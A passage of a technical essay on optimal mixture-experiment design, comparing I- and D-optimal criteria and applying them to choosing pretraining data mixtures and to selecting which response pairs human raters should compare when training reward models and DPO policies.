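When predictions are measured relative to C, the I-optimal design has a 20% lower variance. On the centred criterion, which covers predicted differences between any two blends, its variance is 33% higher. The design is good for comparing each blend with C but poor for comparing A with B, which is a serious weakness if one of them is the best product. With a centred moment matrix, the I-optimal design would be the same as the D-optimal one.

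The I-optimal cocktail design also favours its reference, so some of the reported halving of the variance may come from the choice of reference. We can't tell how much from this example, because the cocktail model includes interactions and its prior allows for unequal utilities. Becerra and Goos print their designs in full, so somebody could find out by scoring them again with a centred matrix.

### When the choice of criterion makes no difference

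The two criteria agree in this example once we centre the matrix because, for additive responses, one simple design is best in several senses. Statisticians have known this since the early 1960s, and it has recently become useful to people who train language models.

Pretraining text comes from several sources, or domains, such as web pages, computer code and scientific papers. To choose the proportions, developers can train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the mixture, and train the large model on the mixture with the best predicted performance. *RegMix*, a 2025 method of this kind, draws the mixtures for the small models at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard probability distribution over proportions.

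Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, ask which mixtures the small models should train on. They prove that if the response is additive and any mixture is allowed, the best plan is to train an equal number of models on each domain alone. This plan minimises the total variance of the coefficients (A-optimality), the volume of their joint confidence region (D-optimality), the variance of the worst-estimated combination of coefficients (E-optimality) and the largest prediction variance over all mixtures.

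The argument also extends to the average prediction variance, which the list leaves out. With m runs on q domains, let M be the sum of xx' over the runs, where x is the vector of proportions in a run. Each run's proportions sum to one, so the entries of M always sum to m, and every design is equally informative about the overall level of performance. Designs differ only in the information they provide about the differences between domains. The diagonal of M sums to at most m, and reaches m only if every run uses a single domain, so pure domains provide the most information about those differences. Averaging uniformly over the simplex treats all domains alike, so favouring one of them has no benefit. Using each pure domain in an equal number of runs is therefore I-optimal too, with an average variance of 2q/(q + 1) times the error variance divided by m.

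This changes when domains interact, because runs on pure domains can't show whether blending helps. The planner then has to decide how many runs to use for blends, and the criteria lead to different numbers, as Goos and colleagues found for rated two-ingredient drinks.

The result also depends on measuring the response directly. In a choice experiment, the information from a comparison includes the factor p(1 − p), which varies from pair to pair unless all utilities are equal. When this factor varies, D-optimal and I-optimal designs can differ even if utility is additive.

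### Interactions in pretraining data

Pretraining data seem to interact. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, reanalysed the public RegMix data, which come from 512 one-million-parameter models, each trained on a different mixture of 17 domains. The outcome was each model's loss on validation text, where lower is better. A full second-order Scheffé model for 17 domains has 153 terms, of which 136 are products of two domains' proportions. Together these products improved the fit far more than chance would explain. Mao and Du then applied a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero, which left 80 terms.

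The four strongest interactions all involve general web text. The coefficient for web text and scientific papers from arXiv is −2.62, so the model predicts that an even blend of the two has a loss 0.66 below the average of the two pure domains. Scientific papers look like a poor choice in the additive part of the model, but a better one when blended with web text. Other pairs have a higher predicted loss when blended than the average of their pure domains. For example, the coefficient for mathematics problems and abstracts of medical papers is +1.62, possibly because the two supply overlapping information.

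Mao and Du compared the Scheffé models with LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees and can fit much more irregular relationships. They fitted all three models to the 512 small runs and used them to rank mixtures left out of the fitting. The table gives the share of mixture pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Model | 1 million parameters (256 mixtures) | 60 million parameters (256 mixtures) | 1 billion parameters (64 mixtures) |
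|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Scheffé | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Sparse second-order Scheffé | 89% | 90% | 94% |
| LightGBM | 96% | 95% | 93% |

At one billion parameters, the second-order Scheffé model and LightGBM perform too similarly to tell which is better with only 64 mixtures. LightGBM is clearly better at the smaller sizes. On the one-million-parameter models, it gets 4.1% of pairs wrong, compared with 10.6% for the Scheffé model. The Scheffé model has coefficients that a person can interpret, and there is a theory for designing experiments with it, but it evidently misses some of the structure in the true relationship.

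### Designed mixtures against random ones

Mao and Du then asked how much a designer could have saved. They searched for a design with the annealing algorithm of Mao and Kessels, using a version of the I-criterion that covers both the first-order and the second-order model. In the resulting 512-run design, most proportions are 0, one half or 1, so a typical run uses one or two domains, whereas the RegMix runs blend many domains in small amounts.

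The I-optimal design did much better than random designs on the criterion it minimizes, average prediction variance. Mao and Du generated 1,000 random designs of 512 runs, which had a relative efficiency of 7% to 8%, so this variance was about 13 times as high for them. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of runs, a random design would need roughly 6,400 to 7,300 runs to match the I-optimal design.

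The saving was much smaller when Mao and Du looked at rankings. They treated the fitted 80-term Scheffé model as the truth, simulated noisy losses for designs of different sizes, refitted the model and ranked the 64 mixtures for the billion-parameter models. In 1,000 simulations at each size, a model fitted to about 350 designed runs ranked the mixtures as well as one fitted to the original 512, though they put the saving at about 25%, which would mean 384 runs.

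The 13-fold advantage in variance saves only a quarter to a third of the runs because a ranking changes only when an error is large enough to reverse the order of two mixtures, and the random runs already rank most pairs correctly. The test mixtures probably also resemble the random training mixtures, so the random design would have data close to the mixtures being tested, whereas the I-criterion averages variance over the whole simplex. For someone choosing a data mixture, the saving in runs is more relevant than the reduction in variance.

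Even that saving depends on the simulation. If we draw a mixture of 17 domains uniformly from the simplex, its largest domain has on average about a fifth of the text. The designed runs mostly use one or two domains, so the model has to predict the losses of many-domain blends with almost no such blends in its training data. This is safe in the simulation because the losses follow the second-order formula exactly. LightGBM's lead on the real data suggests that real losses don't follow it exactly, and Mao and Du acknowledge that their conclusions depend on how well the fitted surface approximates real training. The designed runs still outperformed the originals when they repeated the simulation with a first-order surface, but that surface is simpler than the second-order one, so the result doesn't show whether the designs work when losses are more complex. Because the comparison is with random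 mixtures, it is also stronger evidence for careful design in general than for I-optimality.

Baniecki and colleagues trained models on designed mixtures. In each run, their method gives every domain either its maximum allowed share or nothing, except for at most one domain that gets the remainder. Each domain's maximum depends on how much text it has, so that the large model never sees the same text twice. They chose this scheme because it is D-optimal, and proved that when all domains have the same maximum, it is also A-optimal and E-optimal on average over the random draws.

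With 24 domains and 512 small models, designed and random mixtures both allowed good predictions. A billion-parameter model trained using the designed approach scored 56.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 56.3% for the best rival method. With 288 domains and 1,024 small models, the random mixtures no longer allowed good predictions. Whichever formula the researchers fitted, the correlation between predicted and observed rankings never exceeded 0.39, because the limits on each domain kept the random mixtures close to the natural proportions. The designed mixtures still supported a simple linear model, and the final score was 61.5%, against 55.0% for the best rival.

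The design accounts for only part of those 6.5 points. When Baniecki and colleagues applied their linear method to the random mixtures, they reached 59.7%, so changing the mixtures added 1.8 points. The rest came from how they modelled the results and picked the final mixture. They trained each large model only once, so some of the 1.8 points may be due to luck.

Their experiments also show where a purely additive model can fail. With 24 domains, the mixture chosen using that model consisted of four domains at their maximum shares. A language model trained on it scored 54.3% on HellaSwag, no better than one trained on the natural proportions. The 56.8% came from a version that included diminishing returns for each domain, which spread the text across more domains.

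Extreme mixtures would be less useful with human raters than they are in these studies. A trained model's loss can be measured about equally precisely whether the mixture is good or bad, so a design can use the corners and edges of the simplex without losing information. But a rater comparing two extreme options may find the choice obvious, in which case the label adds almost no information. A design for raters with strong preferences would therefore have to use options that are closer together.

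## Can the features of an AI response be treated as proportions of a mixture?

The planner has to decide which features of an AI response count as ingredients because, unlike a cocktail or a training dataset, a response has no ready-made ingredients to measure. The mixture method applies only if the chosen features are shares of a fixed whole. If a writer could increase one feature without reducing any of the others, the features are not a mixture.

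### Dividing a fixed number of words

Suppose a developer wants 200-word answers to everyday safety questions, such as whether leftover rice is safe to eat. An answer with 120 words of explanation, 50 of examples and 30 of caveats is the mixture (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). Because the length is fixed, adding 20 words of caveats means cutting 20 words of explanation or examples.

This is a real mixture, and Scheffé's second-order model seems reasonable for it. If examples help people follow an explanation, the product of the explanation and example shares will have a positive coefficient. Five coefficients must be estimated from raters' choices, and the derivation of the I-criterion is unchanged.

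The planner needs a rule for counting how much of each ingredient a response contains, and a different rule would put the same response at a different point in the triangle. The sentence "Rice left out overnight can make you ill, though this is rare" is partly an example and partly a caveat. Greetings and offers of further help are none of the three ingredients, so the planner must either add a fourth ingredient or ban them from the responses.

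### Weights on several objectives

Some reward models score several qualities separately and combine the scores. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) train one network with two outputs. One is trained on pairwise choices, and the other predicts scores for attributes such as correctness and verbosity. One version of their reward is the plain average of the attribute scores, which corresponds to equal weights at the centre of the simplex.

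A planner could use a mixture design to find out which weights people prefer. Raters can't compare weights directly, so they would have to compare responses written under different weights. If rᵢ(y) is the score of response y on attribute i, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight, the best policy under the penalised objective gives y a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/τ).

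Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving τ, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. So if τ is fixed, making the weights sum to one loses nothing. If τ can vary, 1/τ acts as the total amount of the mixture.

But these proportions describe influence rather than text. If correctness scores vary ten times as much between responses as politeness scores do, equal weights leave politeness with almost no influence, so the planner has to put the scores on a common scale first. The policy also writes a different response each time, which adds noise to every comparison between two sets of weights. The method can combine only attribute scores that already exist. Zhang and colleagues found that attribute labels are scarce and that a weak attribute model can make the combined reward worse. In one test, averaging a weak attribute model with a model trained on pairwise choices did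 worse than using the pairwise model alone.

### Qualities that can rise together

Accuracy, politeness and clarity fail the check, because a good editor can often improve all three at once. Suppose we score them out of ten anyway and divide each score by the total.

| Response | Accuracy, politeness, clarity | As shares |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 2, 2 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 |
| B | 8, 8, 8 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
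| C | 2, 2, 2 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

B and C have the same shares, so a mixture model predicts a tie between an excellent response and a terrible one. If raters care most about accuracy, a first-order model also predicts that A beats B, even though B is just as accurate and better in the other two respects. Shares leave out the overall level of quality, which is probably what raters care about most.

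Adding the total score as another variable would restore the lost information, since each score is its share times the total. But modeling the three scores directly and letting each vary independently is simpler. The I-criterion still applies if the planner averages the prediction variance over a box instead of a simplex.

Angermayr, Neuendorf and Scherr (2026), in *Patient-Centered Communication Preferences in AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots*, ran a choice experiment with a D-efficient design in which features could vary independently. They gave six communication features two levels each, which makes 64 possible chatbots. A pilot with 150 people supplied the prior for a design of 24 pairs, and each of 268 US adults judged eight of those pairs. Participants strongly wanted both reflective listening and the assessment of multiple symptoms, but in a mixture model more of one would have meant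 less of the other.

Independent features also allow weaker assumptions about utility. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) presents an algorithm that requires only that an evaluator's judgement never falls when a criterion improves, and proves that the algorithm does as well as linear regression up to a constant factor. On a simplex, this assumption would not constrain utility at all, because no mixture has more of every ingredient than another.

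### Which features predict choices?

Whether mixtures are useful for reward modelling depends partly on how many of the features that raters respond to are proportions of a whole. Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's In My Human Feedback?*, 2025) looked for features that raters respond to in seven preference datasets. They trained a network to summarise how the two responses in a pair differ, using 32 features, about four of which are active in a typical pair. They had a language model describe each feature in words, then estimated how much each one changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

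The table shows some of their results. The last column is a judgement, not from their paper, about whether each feature could be a share of a fixed-length text.

| Feature | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) | A share of the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19 | No |
| Refuses the request | Chatbot Arena | −31 | No |
| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 | No |
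| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 | Partly |
| Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | Reddit | +10 | Yes |
| Emphasises practical steps over advice about mindset | Community Alignment | +17 | Yes |
| Emphasises eco-friendly options | Community Alignment | −34 | Yes |

Some strong preferences concern how a response divides its space, but others concern format, tone or whether it answers at all, and a mixture model alone would miss these. The effects are correlations, and some depend on the prompts. For example, Movva and colleagues think raters disliked eco-friendly advice because it was irrelevant to the questions, not because they disliked the environment.

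Named features capture a good part of what is predictable about choices. The features that Movva and colleagues found reached an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model that reads the full text. AUC measures how well a model separates preferred from rejected responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The features therefore achieve about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

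Response features can also improve a reward model that already reads the text. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses, and how closely it matches the prompt. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, the AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Each feature had a weak effect by itself, and the interactions mattered more. This favours a utility model with product terms, although none of the four features is a proportion of a mixture.

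Existing feature lists rarely show how preference depends on the proportions of a response's ingredients, which is what a mixture experiment measures. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fits a linear preference model with 50 named features to HH-RLHF. One of the largest coefficients, 0.197, belongs to "provides detailed explanations and examples". This feature combines explanations with examples, so a developer can't use its coefficient to decide how to divide 200 words between them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to explain a reward model's preferences by naming behaviours that a small edit could add or remove. Such behaviours are either present or absent, so they suit a design like that of Angermayr and colleagues better than a mixture design.

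### Length, tone and the prompt

Length and tone can enter as process variables, like the serving temperature of a cocktail. Let z be the length of the response. The compromise model that Becerra and Goos use for process variables becomes

U = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ γᵢxᵢz + αz².

Each γᵢ describes how the value of ingredient i changes with length. If every γᵢ equals the same γ, their terms add up to γz, so length changes the value of every blend by the same amount and the best blend is the same at every length.

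The ideal share of caveats probably depends on the length of the answer. Suppose readers want one 20-word warning however long the answer is. The ideal share of caveats is then 40% in a 50-word answer, 10% in a 200-word answer and 2% in a 1,000-word answer. Becerra and Goos mention a similar case from transport research, where people's preferred split of a mobility budget between a car and public transport depends on the size of the budget. In the caveat example, the ideal share is 20 divided by the length, so a planner might do better to define z as one over the length than as the length itself.

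Tone can be measured with a formality score. If both responses in a pair have the same length and tone, any effect of length or tone that is the same for every blend cancels out, and raters' choices show only how length and tone change the value of the ingredients. To also learn whether people prefer longer answers, a planner has to vary length within pairs.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the prompt's own effect cancels. But the prompt can change which blend is best, since a question about medicine probably needs more caveats than one about film. Letting each ingredient's value differ between two types of prompt adds q − 1 coefficients for q ingredients, or two in the three-ingredient example. A cocktail experiment avoids this complication because every participant has the same task, choosing a drink.

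### The number of coefficients

With q ingredients, a second-order choice model has (q² + q)/2 − 1 coefficients and a special-cubic model has (q³ + 5q)/6 − 1. A design needs at least one distinct pair for each coefficient, so with ten ingredients it needs at least 54 pairs for the second-order model and 174 for the special-cubic model.

If raters are nearly indifferent and the planner uses a D-optimal design, the planner needs 100 labels per coefficient to keep the standard error of every predicted utility difference below 0.2. Near a tie, a difference of 0.2 changes the choice probability by about five percentage points. The estimate follows from Kiefer and Wolfowitz's result, which implies that the predicted difference has a variance of at most 4r/N for any pair, where r is the number of coefficients and N is the number of labels.

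| Model | Coefficients, 3 ingredients | Coefficients, 10 ingredients | Labels, 10 ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order, ingredients only | 5 | 54 | 5,400 |
| Length and tone affect every blend equally | 8 | 57 | 5,700 |
| Length and tone change the value of each ingredient | 14 | 77 | 7,700 |
| Length and tone also change every interaction | 23 | 219 | 21,900 |
| Special-cubic, ingredients only | 6 | 174 | 17,400 |

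The third row is the compromise model, which also includes squares of length and tone. At $1.30 a label, the ten-ingredient version would cost about $10,000. The same model with three ingredients needs 1,400 labels, or about $1,800. Stronger preferences would raise these numbers because lopsided comparisons provide less information. Many of the interactions may be negligible, as in the pretraining data, but the planner doesn't know in advance which ones, so it makes sense to start with three to five broad ingredients.

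### Excluding absurd responses

The corners of the triangle are a problem for text because nobody wants a response made of a single ingredient, such as caveats. The 1997 cocktail tasting avoided pure lemon juice by requiring at least 30% mango, 15% blackcurrant and 10% lemon.

These minimums use up 55% of the glass, and the design decides how to fill the other 45%. If aᵢ is the true proportion of an ingredient, Lᵢ its minimum and L the sum of the minimums, then

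xᵢ = (aᵢ − Lᵢ)/(1 − L)

is the ingredient's share of the part that can vary. Statisticians call these shares pseudocomponents. They are non-negative and sum to one, so they form a full simplex and the usual formulas apply. A cocktail with 50% mango, 30% blackcurrant and 20% lemon has pseudocomponents of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The table gives the three corners, along with 200-word responses that follow the same minimums for explanation, examples and caveats.

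| Pseudocomponents | Mango, blackcurrant, lemon | Words of explanation, examples, caveats |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 75%, 15%, 10% | 150, 30, 20 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 30%, 60%, 10% | 60, 120, 20 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 30%, 15%, 55% | 60, 30, 110 |

The last response is still more than half caveats. A planner could limit caveats to 30% by raising the minimum for explanation to 50% and the minimum for examples to 20%. A separate maximum of 30% on caveats would instead cut off a corner of the triangle. The remaining region is not a simplex, so the Gamma formula no longer gives the moment matrix, and Becerra and Goos's program does not handle such regions. They expect the extension to be straightforward because an existing algorithm for rated mixtures already handles such regions.

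Tight bounds make the remaining responses more alike. With the cocktail minimums, first-order differences in utility are only 45% as large as on the full triangle. If raters are nearly indifferent, the prediction error for a given number of labels stays about the same, so distinguishing good blends from bad ones as reliably as before would take about five times as many labels (1/0.45² ≈ 4.9).

### Writing responses to order

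Unlike a bartender measuring out 30% blackcurrant syrup, a language model may not produce the proportions that a designer requests. Total length is the easiest part to control, at least for short answers. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models came close to word limits of 50 to 200. When the limit was 1,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 88% of it and Grok 4 used only 28%. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of planning with a 3,000-word limit, GPT-6 Astra stayed within the limit in all 50 of its main runs, while Claude Opus 5 reached the limit in 27 of 30.

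The unit in which the designer requests length also matters. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) reports that limits in characters or sentences do not reliably constrain the length of GPT-5's responses. A designer would probably do better to ask for 120 words of explanation and 30 words of caveats than for eight sentences of explanation and two of caveats.

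Changing one feature without changing others is harder. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts with specified changes to reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length. They put all four features on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the distance between the requested and actual results. The median distance was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.770 for feature levels chosen at random. Much of the movement was in unrequested directions. The model's median score for these side effects was 0.718, equivalent to moving at 46 degrees from the requested direction.

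For example, when the researchers asked for harder text without mentioning formality, the result also became more formal. Errors were larger when they asked for harder but less formal text than when they asked for harder and more formal text. The newest models in this study date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Within the study, though, newer and larger models mostly came closer to the requested size of change and barely reduced side effects.

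*RATE* (2024) detects such side effects by rewriting a response to change one attribute, then rewriting it again to change that attribute back. The second rewrite did not restore the original distribution of reward scores, so the rewrites must have changed other things. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect single-attribute rewrites intractable and trains on approximate ones.

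A response that misses its target proportions does little harm if the planner measures the actual proportions and uses them in both the design and the analysis. Unmeasured side effects do more harm because they can bias the estimates. If responses with more caveats are also more formal and the model omits formality, the estimated effect of caveats will include raters' reactions to formality. Including formality removes this bias but makes the estimates less precise. When two features have a correlation of 0.9 across the comparisons, the variance of each estimated coefficient is about five times what it would be without the correlation.

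Raters may also perceive different proportions from the ones the planner counted. Someone who gives caveats half as much attention as the rest would experience a 60-20-20 split as roughly 67-22-11. If every rater did this, it would only change the shape of the utility function, which the model estimates from the counted proportions anyway. Differences in attention between raters are more of a problem. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimates how long annotators look at each word of the responses they compare, and such data could show how much attention varies.

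Angermayr and colleagues avoided these production problems by showing people descriptions of chatbots instead of actual responses. That works for learning what people say they want, but a reward model has to score text, and people's stated preferences can differ from their choices between real texts. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants ranked response length sixth of the eight attributes in its group, yet length is a well-known predictor of those choices.

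### Choosing from a pool

A planner can generate many responses instead of requesting particular ones, measure their features, and use the I-optimality criterion to choose pairs from the pool. Two hundred responses to one prompt make 19,900 possible pairs, which a computer searches for the set with the lowest average prediction variance. An AI judge could make each measurement for less than a cent, so measuring the whole pool might cost little more than one human label.

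A pool of responses is useful only if they vary in the features being studied. If every response has about 10% caveats, no choice of pairs can show whether people would prefer 30%. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose raters had received the same instructions for starting conversations. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differed more in content.

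A narrow pool of responses can greatly increase the number of labels needed. Suppose the share of caveats varies naturally between 5% and 15%, whereas the cocktail minimums would let it range from 10% to 55%. The largest difference within a pair is then 10 percentage points instead of 45. When raters are nearly indifferent, information grows with the square of the difference, so estimating the first-order effect of caveats equally well takes about 20 times as many labels with the natural pool.

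Generating more responses is a slow way to reach unusual combinations. When Chang and colleagues kept the best of several attempts by a small Llama model, doubling the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031. Reinforcement learning worked better in a simpler test with two features, where it cut the average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts. Side effects remained, however, and reinforcement learning also produces a specialised model whose responses may not resemble those of the model the developer is trying to improve.

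Combining the two approaches seems most practical. The developer can ask the current model for responses with a wide range of mixtures, measure the proportions in each response, and compute the design over those measurements. If a request for 30% caveats yields a response with 22%, that response still widens the pool, and the design can include it at 22%.

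## Over which responses should prediction error be averaged?

An I-optimal mixture design weights every blend on the simplex equally when averaging prediction error. This suits a drinks company that might sell any blend. A trained policy writes some kinds of response very often and others almost never, so a developer may want to use labels to reduce the errors that affect what the policy writes.

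In the two-ingredient example, equal weighting can waste labels. Suppose raters are indifferent and the policy only ever chooses between pure A and the half-and-half blend. With N labels, the simplex-wide design, which compares A, B and the blend with one another, estimates the utility difference between A and the blend with a variance of about 8.25/N. If raters compared only those two, the variance would be 4/N. The simplex-wide design therefore needs about twice as many labels to estimate this difference, the only one relevant to the policy, with the same precision.

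*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with a robot that collects food. The robot can move only four steps, and it can ask its owner to rate each of four foods. Two routes might be best. Both include the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so only the ratings of the apple and the corn can affect the choice. A method that tries to learn the reward equally well everywhere would ask about all four foods.

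### How errors in the reward affect the policy

Suppose the reward model's score for response y is wrong by e(y). Because rewards enter the best policy as exp(reward/τ), the error shifts the log-probability of y by e(y)/τ, apart from a constant. The penalised objective then falls by exactly τ times the divergence between the policy that the developer gets and the best one. For small errors, this divergence is about half the variance of the shifts, which gives

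loss ≈ Var(e)/(2τ),

with the variance calculated over responses drawn from the best policy.

If utility is a weighted sum of features f(y), averaging over the labels that raters might give leads to

average loss ≈ tr(M⁻¹W_π)/(2τ),

where W_π is the covariance matrix of the features across the policy's responses. This is the I-criterion with a different moment matrix. The centred matrix for the simplex is the covariance matrix of f(x) when all blends are equally likely, and W_π uses the policy's probabilities instead. The trace is now half the average variance of the predicted utility difference between two responses that the policy writes independently.

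For example, with 300 labels, τ = 0.5, and a policy that chooses A and the blend equally often, the average loss is about 0.007 units of utility with the simplex-wide design and 0.003 with direct comparisons. Both losses are small because the loss depends on the square of the error.

A real policy would probably write something like pure B occasionally. The middle row of this table shows the best way to divide labels among the same three comparisons for a policy that writes A 45% of the time, the blend 45% and B 10%.

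| Design | Labels for A against the blend | Variance of A − blend | Variance of A − B | Average variance over the simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex-wide | 31% | 8.2/N | 7.6/N | 1.20/N |
| Weighted by the policy | 53% | 6.2/N | 10.1/N | 1.34/N |
| A against the blend only | 100% | 4/N | No estimate | No estimate |

Choosing the wrong one of the first two designs raises variance only slightly here. The policy-weighted design's average variance over the simplex is 12% above the minimum, and the simplex-wide design's policy-weighted variance is 11% above the minimum. The last design is much riskier because it provides no information about B, which would be needed if the policy ever started to use B.

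### A criterion based on the final policy

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, prove that a criterion of this form determines how good the final policy can be, up to constant factors. They consider a developer who generates many responses to each prompt but can afford to label only some of the pairs. The developer picks n pairs at random according to a design D, has people label them, and trains a policy with DPO. Han and colleagues judge D by the gap between this policy's penalised objective and that of the best policy. They recommend minimising

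tr(I(θ)Σ_D†).

For each pair of responses, let g be the gradient of the difference in their DPO implied rewards with respect to the model's parameters. Σ_D is the average of gg' over the comparisons in the design. If the model is linear, g is the feature difference d multiplied by the penalty τ. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions that can be estimated from comparisons. It ignores, for example, a constant added to the score of every response to a prompt.

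I(θ) is the policy's Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the policy's responses depend on each parameter. For a linear model, it is the covariance matrix of the features across the policy's responses, averaged over prompts, so it plays the role of W_π. In their appendix, Han and colleagues call the version they implement a "feature-space I-optimal objective".

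Their upper bound applies to DPO. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once n is large enough, the gap is at most

(C/n) × tr(I(θ)Σ_D†),

where θ is the parameter of the best policy and C depends on δ and on limits that the theory places on the model. The lower bound applies to any way of estimating a policy in this model from the same labels. If θ comes from a prior distribution, the average gap is at least τ/(2n) times the average trace. A design with half the trace thus halves both the guarantee for DPO and the limit on what any method could achieve. The bounds match only up to constants, so they do not predict the actual gap.

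The proofs need several assumptions:

- Raters follow the logit model, and some parameter value reproduces the best policy exactly.
- The model's scores are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters.
- Each prompt's pool contains responses that differ in every direction the comparisons could reveal, and the design gives each of those directions some weight.
- For the upper bound, DPO's expected loss has a single lowest point.

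Han and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may meet these conditions only approximately.

Σ_D also leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which measures how much information a rater's choice gives. The proofs can ignore this factor because bounded scores keep it above some minimum, so omitting it changes only the constants. In practice, the omission can matter a great deal. In the earlier single-feature example, the pair with a feature difference of 4 needed about 20 times as many comparisons as the pair with a difference of 1, yet under Σ_D it would count as 16 times more informative. If raters have strong preferences, a planner should put p(1 − p) back, as the I-optimal choice designs do.

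The criterion also depends on the best policy, which nobody knows before labelling, so Han and colleagues use the starting model instead. They prove that the resulting design is nearly optimal if the starting model's parameters are close enough to the best policy's. The guarantee weakens as the distance between the two sets of parameters grows, and it does not cover large differences.

### Experiments with policy weighting

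Han and colleagues first simulated raters who followed the logit model exactly. In one simulation, the responses came from a fixed list and had similar rewards, and the starting policy strongly favoured a few of them. The design based on the starting policy did almost as well as one based on the true best policy, and both did clearly better than choosing pairs uniformly. Choosing responses in proportion to the starting policy did worst and barely improved with more labels.

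The criterion uses the policy's probabilities to weight prediction errors, but those probabilities don't directly determine which comparisons to make. Suppose the policy writes one response 90% of the time, a second 9% and a third 1%, and raters compare the second and third only with the first. If raters are nearly indifferent, the best number of labels for each comparison is roughly proportional to the square root of the less common response's probability. The second response should therefore get about three times as many labels as the third, rather than the nine times that proportional sampling would give it. For the same average error, this split needs about a fifth fewer labels than either a proportional or an equal split. When there are many responses and few labels, proportional sampling may also leave many responses with no labels.

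In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) make the related point that including a poor response in a comparison can show more about which features people value than comparing two excellent but similar responses. They also select pairs before labelling, but they aim to limit the largest gap, across all prompts, between the chosen response and the best one.

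Han and colleagues also simulated 200 prompts with 16 possible responses each and 12 features. Their design had the smallest average gap at every budget they tried. The gap was 4% to 44% smaller than with Dope, a method based on D-optimal design, and 58% to 61% smaller than with ActiveDPO. The comparison with Dope is more relevant to the choice of weights because both methods plan the whole batch in advance. ActiveDPO normally updates its choices as labels arrive, but here it had to choose the whole batch at once. The gaps are averages over only five simulated problems, each with 20 repetitions.

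The next experiment used GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. In one task, the researchers chose 175 pairs to label from 1,000 prompts with two responses each. In the other, they chose one of the 28 possible pairs from the eight responses to each of 175 prompts. In both tasks, policies trained on the designed comparisons achieved a better trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model. The results cover seven settings of the penalty, with 30 independent runs for the first task and 80 for the second.

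In these tasks, the method was compared with taking the first 175 pairs or the first two responses, which is an arbitrary selection. The experiment therefore supports careful selection over arbitrary selection, but it doesn't show that policy weighting is better than an ordinary I-optimal or D-optimal design. The implementation also seems to count the policy twice. The eight responses were already sampled from the starting model, so an equal-weight average over them would represent its policy. Han and colleagues also weighted them by their estimated probabilities, which concentrates the criterion on the most likely responses.

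Finally, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's HH data. They reduced its internal representation of each response to 128 features and used these to select 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs that people had already labelled. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those human raters had preferred. The designed selections gave higher win rates than arbitrary selections of the same size at all three sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's writing is.

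With 500 test prompts per temperature, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the consistency across settings is more persuasive than any single difference. Two selections that each contain half of the pool would normally share about half of their pairs, which also limits how much the trained models can differ. Each prompt had only one pair, so the experiment tested which prompts to label, not which responses to compare.

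### Predicting the winner

With policy weighting, the goal is still to estimate the size of each utility difference. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim only to predict which response in each pair people prefer. An estimated difference of 3 with a margin of error of 2 is very imprecise, but it is enough to identify the preferred response. A smaller margin of 0.5 isn't enough when the estimated difference is 0.1, because the true difference could favor either response.

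If the true utilities were known, their ideal design would minimise the largest value, over all pairs in the pool, of

√(d'M⁻¹d) / |d'θ|.

The numerator is the standard error of the predicted utility difference, and the denominator is the size of the true difference. The G-optimality criterion uses only the numerator. With the division, a pair with a true difference of 2 can have ten times the standard error of a pair with a true difference of 0.2 and still have the same ratio.

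Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save in a simple case with d pairs, each of which depends on its own feature. The utility difference is 1 in all but one pair, where it is a small number ε. The number of labels needed to identify a winner grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the close pair needs about 1/ε² labels and each of the others needs only a few. A method that tries to reduce the largest uncertainty keeps labelling all the pairs about equally often until the close one is settled, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's method stops labelling a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs on the order of d + 1/ε² labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

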